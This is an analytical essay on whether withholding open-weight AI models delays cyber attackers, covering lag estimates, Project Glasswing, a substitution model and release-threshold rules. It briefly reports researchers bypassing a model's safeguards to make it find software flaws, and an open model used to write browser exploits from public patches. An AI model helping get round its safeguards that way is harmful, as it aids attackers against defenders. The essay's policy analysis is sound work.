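A developer that expects a foreign rival to publish a similar model anyway may conclude that holding back its own weights is pointless. Attackers would use the rival's model instead, and the rival would win the users and influence that a popular open model brings. OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 seems to support this, since two young researchers published a replica six months after OpenAI withheld the full model.

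The argument holds only if the rival's model will be about as good, will come soon, and would be published whatever the first developer did. The last condition is doubtful because developers learn from each other's open models, as NVIDIA did from Qwen and R1, so one release can bring the next one forward. If two developers each publish because they expect the other to, both will have predicted correctly, even though neither release was inevitable.

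Even if all three assumptions hold, they show only that withholding the weights causes a delay. The delay helps if it is long enough for defenders to use and slows attackers more than defenders.

### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, AISI found an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

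AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw, breaking a cipher or working out what a compiled program does. Eight normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience, while 18 need only a general technical background. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran the models in simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

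| Open-weight model | Closest closed models on the narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months from these results. The lag had been six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

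AISI warned in July that open models might not match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, matched an even later Anthropic model, from June, on three new and better-protected networks. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held". Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reports a similar gap for GLM-5.3 in October.

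The lag in general ability looks shorter. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, give an average of four months for early 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. But *How far behind are open models* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public questions. If so, the popular benchmarks make open models look like closer substitutes for closed ones than they are.

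All these figures measure the distance to the best closed models, so they apply to a developer at the frontier. A developer further back gains less time by withholding its weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2 and Moonshot had kept to its plans, an open-weight model that was better at hacking would still have been available 41 days later. The argument that restraint is pointless was therefore much stronger for Z.ai than for Anthropic.

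### What can defenders do in a few months?

Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to use the delay. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix it before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

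Mozilla could repair its code quickly because it has staff to do so. Much other software depends on volunteers, and repairs to it were slow. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 by 22 May. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

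The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic reasonably replies that publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. It also points out that the usual 90 days for repairs had barely begun and that it probably missed some fixes that nobody announced. Outsiders still cannot check most of the 10,000 findings, and the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is.

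A fix can even help attackers for a time. Firefox is open source, so Mozilla's repairs can appear in its public code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to work out what such repairs were for and write working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need time to get updates onto people's machines as well as to write them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one critic's point that a hospital cannot change its methods within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

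Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, a little over four months after Project Glasswing began. Two months later, a burst of critical flaws in widely used software was disclosed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the fears he had played down earlier that month. He saw Black October as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, though he also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working". The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders who use AI to search their code also disclose many flaws.

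In a few months, a well-staffed company can repair much of its own software, but volunteers and hospitals can't catch up. A developer that withholds its weights and does nothing else gives defenders no head start.

### Who is delayed?

Withholding a model can backfire if attackers find a substitute sooner than defenders do. Commey built a mathematical model of this problem in July 2026. It has three groups:

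- *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can steal the weights, distil the hosted model or find a comparable one abroad.
- *Opportunistic adversaries* have few of these options, and their number grows as access becomes cheaper.
- *Distributed defenders* are the many organisations and volunteers that protect their own systems.

While the developer withholds its model, each group may find an adequate substitute at any time. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one stays constant from day to day, at a rate of λ a year, so the probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model would add *q* to the group's abilities, publishing it now raises the group's expected ability at time *t* by

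*q* × e^(−λ*t*).

A group that would have found a substitute for the model anyway gains nothing from the publication of its weights. If the model is equally useful to two groups, the group that is slower to find substitutes gains more from publication. Withholding the weights therefore gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders if, and only if, the attackers find substitutes faster.

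Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. With *q* set to 1 for everyone, the results after one year are as follows.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 1.00 |

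Publishing the weights helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers here, but it helps opportunists most. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how much damage opportunists can do with the model and how much protection defenders can build with it. With different rates, publication can help sophisticated attackers more than defenders. In another of Commey's examples, the attackers' rate is 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5, and publication adds 0.82 to the attackers' ability and 0.22 to the defenders'.

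Commey's assumptions fit theft and distillation better than they fit a rival's release. In the model, each group finds its substitute independently, but when a rival publishes weights, everyone can download them on the same day, including opportunists, who therefore no longer wait very long. If a rival's release is their only way to get a substitute, and it comes after five and a half months on average, the middle of AISI's range, their rate is about 2.2 a year. Publishing now would then add 0.58 to their expected ability after three months but only 0.11 after a year, so the claim that restraint is pointless is close to true over a year but badly wrong over three months.

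Commey also calculates how likely it is that early access gives selected defenders a real head start. They must put protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the developer publishes after τ years, the probability is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5, which means that defenders take nearly five months on average. With an attackers' rate of 0.95, a head start of four months succeeds about half the time. A head start of two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3, succeeds 9% of the time. Slow defenders may gain little even from a long delay. If they take two years on average and attackers need only three months, a full year gives an 11% chance.

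Commey compares whole policies by accounting for the benefits of access, the harm done by opportunists, the nuisance that safeguards cause honest users, and the harm from being unable to recall published weights. Across 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, publishing at once with safeguards does best in 43.6%, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Safeguards are worth including because they deter some opportunists, even though a skilled attacker can remove them.

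Commey stresses that these percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not the odds that a policy is right. With narrower ranges, keeping the model closed wins in 7.7% of cases, and with wider ones in 32.3%. The conditions that favor or count against keeping a model closed are more useful than the percentages. It does best where opportunists could do severe harm and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. It does worst where attackers already have a substitute and the developer's restrictions mostly keep out defenders, unless it still prevents enough misuse by opportunists to outweigh the harm to defenders.

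Nobody has measured the rates for any real model. They can't be inferred from AISI's lag, because a criminal group may steal a model before an open equivalent exists, and a small hospital may be unable to run the open model when it arrives. Commey therefore wants anyone who claims that a restriction gives defenders more time to name the groups it affects, list their other options, and say what protection defenders will have in place and by when.

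### A real restriction: June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US order made it switch both models off. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the order required a licence to export either model to any foreign person. A Chinese developer released an open model within days of the order, which makes the case a real test of the argument.

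Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June and published the weights three days later. Its announcement referred to moments when "some cutting-edge models suddenly become unavailable", according to GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026). Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the restriction did not cause the release, but it did give the company excellent publicity. The Next Web reports that Z.ai's shares rose 33%.

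*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, shows how good a substitute the model was. The comparison left out Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but included Mythos Preview, the predecessor that Anthropic had kept from the public, and Opus 4.8, which customers could still use.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |
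| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Mathematics competition for schools (PUMaC 2024) | 95.5 | 97.3 | 97.7 |

GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as the best models at answering science and mathematics questions, but it was a poor substitute for them at writing exploits, where it scored well under half as high as Mythos Preview. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, released in February, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

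Direct comparisons with Fable 5 are also mixed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51 and Fable 5 a score of 60 on a common index of ability. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Fable 5 was clearly better at producing business documents, while GLM-5.2 was slightly better at training small language models. A customer who lost Fable 5 could therefore use an open model for some of the same work, but Opus 4.8 was still on sale and was usually the better replacement.

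The government imposed the controls because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing new. Weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it says it reviewed the evidence with the government. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a filter against the technique.

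Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and no open model came close to it in June. But only vetted defenders had access to it, so switching it off took it away from people using it to repair software. About 100 security leaders complained about this in an open letter three days after the order. In Commey's terms, the restriction delayed defenders and probably did little to delay attackers.

Withholding the *weights* of Mythos 5 was more useful. If Anthropic had published them in June, anyone could have used the model's full hacking ability, without filters or monitoring, about five months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 could do much of what ordinary customers did with Fable 5, but it did not give attackers what they would have gained from the weights of Mythos 5.

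### Five per cent at a time

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by comparing it with what people could already use. It also proposed an industry scale for rating ways to get around a model's safeguards. The scale's first criterion is how far a technique takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Developers of open weights make the same comparison when they use a relative threshold, which lets them publish a model if its marginal risk is low. Such a rule can permit almost anything if developers apply it repeatedly.

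Suppose the rule is that a new model may exceed the strongest open-weight model by at most 5% on a test of dangerous ability. The first release raises the level from 100 to 105. The second may then go 5% above 105, to 110.25, and after ten releases the level is

100 × 1.05^10 = 163.

The level has risen by 63%, and none of the ten developers broke the rule. The fifteenth release would bring it to more than double its starting point. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference and that another developer would soon have published a similar one.

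Between June and November 2026, the lead in hacking among open-weight models passed from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3, then to GLM-5.3 and apparently to Kimi K3.1 Pro. At that pace, ten such releases would take only about a year and a half.

The actual steps were also much larger than 5%. By Z.ai's figures, the best open-weight score on ExploitBench rose by 32%, from 24.4% to 32.2%, and then by 69%, to 54.4%. A strict 5% rule would have stopped both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Developers with relative thresholds use phrases such as "no significant advance", which set no number and so leave room for larger steps. A percentage limit has its own problem, because a 5% higher test score does not mean 5% more harm. A small rise can matter a lot if it turns an exploit that nearly works into one that does.

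An absolute limit on dangerous capabilities doesn't rise each time another developer publishes a stronger model, but it also ignores the models attackers can already get. Suppose the limit is 60 points on a test of those capabilities, and another company has already published a model that scores 65. Withholding a model that scores 62 denies it to researchers and hospitals but protects hardly anyone, because attackers can download the stronger one.

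A developer comparing its model with existing open ones should consider cost and hardware requirements as well as scores. AISI found that on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the cheaper model. A new model that scores no higher than existing open ones may still add risk if it is much cheaper or runs on ordinary hardware.

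A combined rule would set the normal ceiling at the absolute limit minus a safety margin. A developer could publish a model above the ceiling only if an equally capable open-weight model was already available to download and the new one would not be cheaper or easier to misuse. Below the ceiling, developers could still compare models, but would measure the increase from a fixed date as well as from the latest release. If the rule allowed 5% per release and 20% in total since 1 January, three 5% increases would bring the total to 15.8%, and a fourth would break the rule at 21.6%. Someone would then have to decide openly whether society was ready for more. DeepSeek's December policy partly follows this approach by setting red lines alongside its comparisons with rival models.

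The exception for existing substitutes has a drawback, because one careless developer's release can allow every other developer to publish equivalent models. But those later developers add much less harm than the first, which could not have used the exception because no equivalent was available yet. It could only have predicted that one would appear. Even if that prediction is right, AISI's figures suggest that a frontier developer publishing now would give attackers the model four to seven months early.
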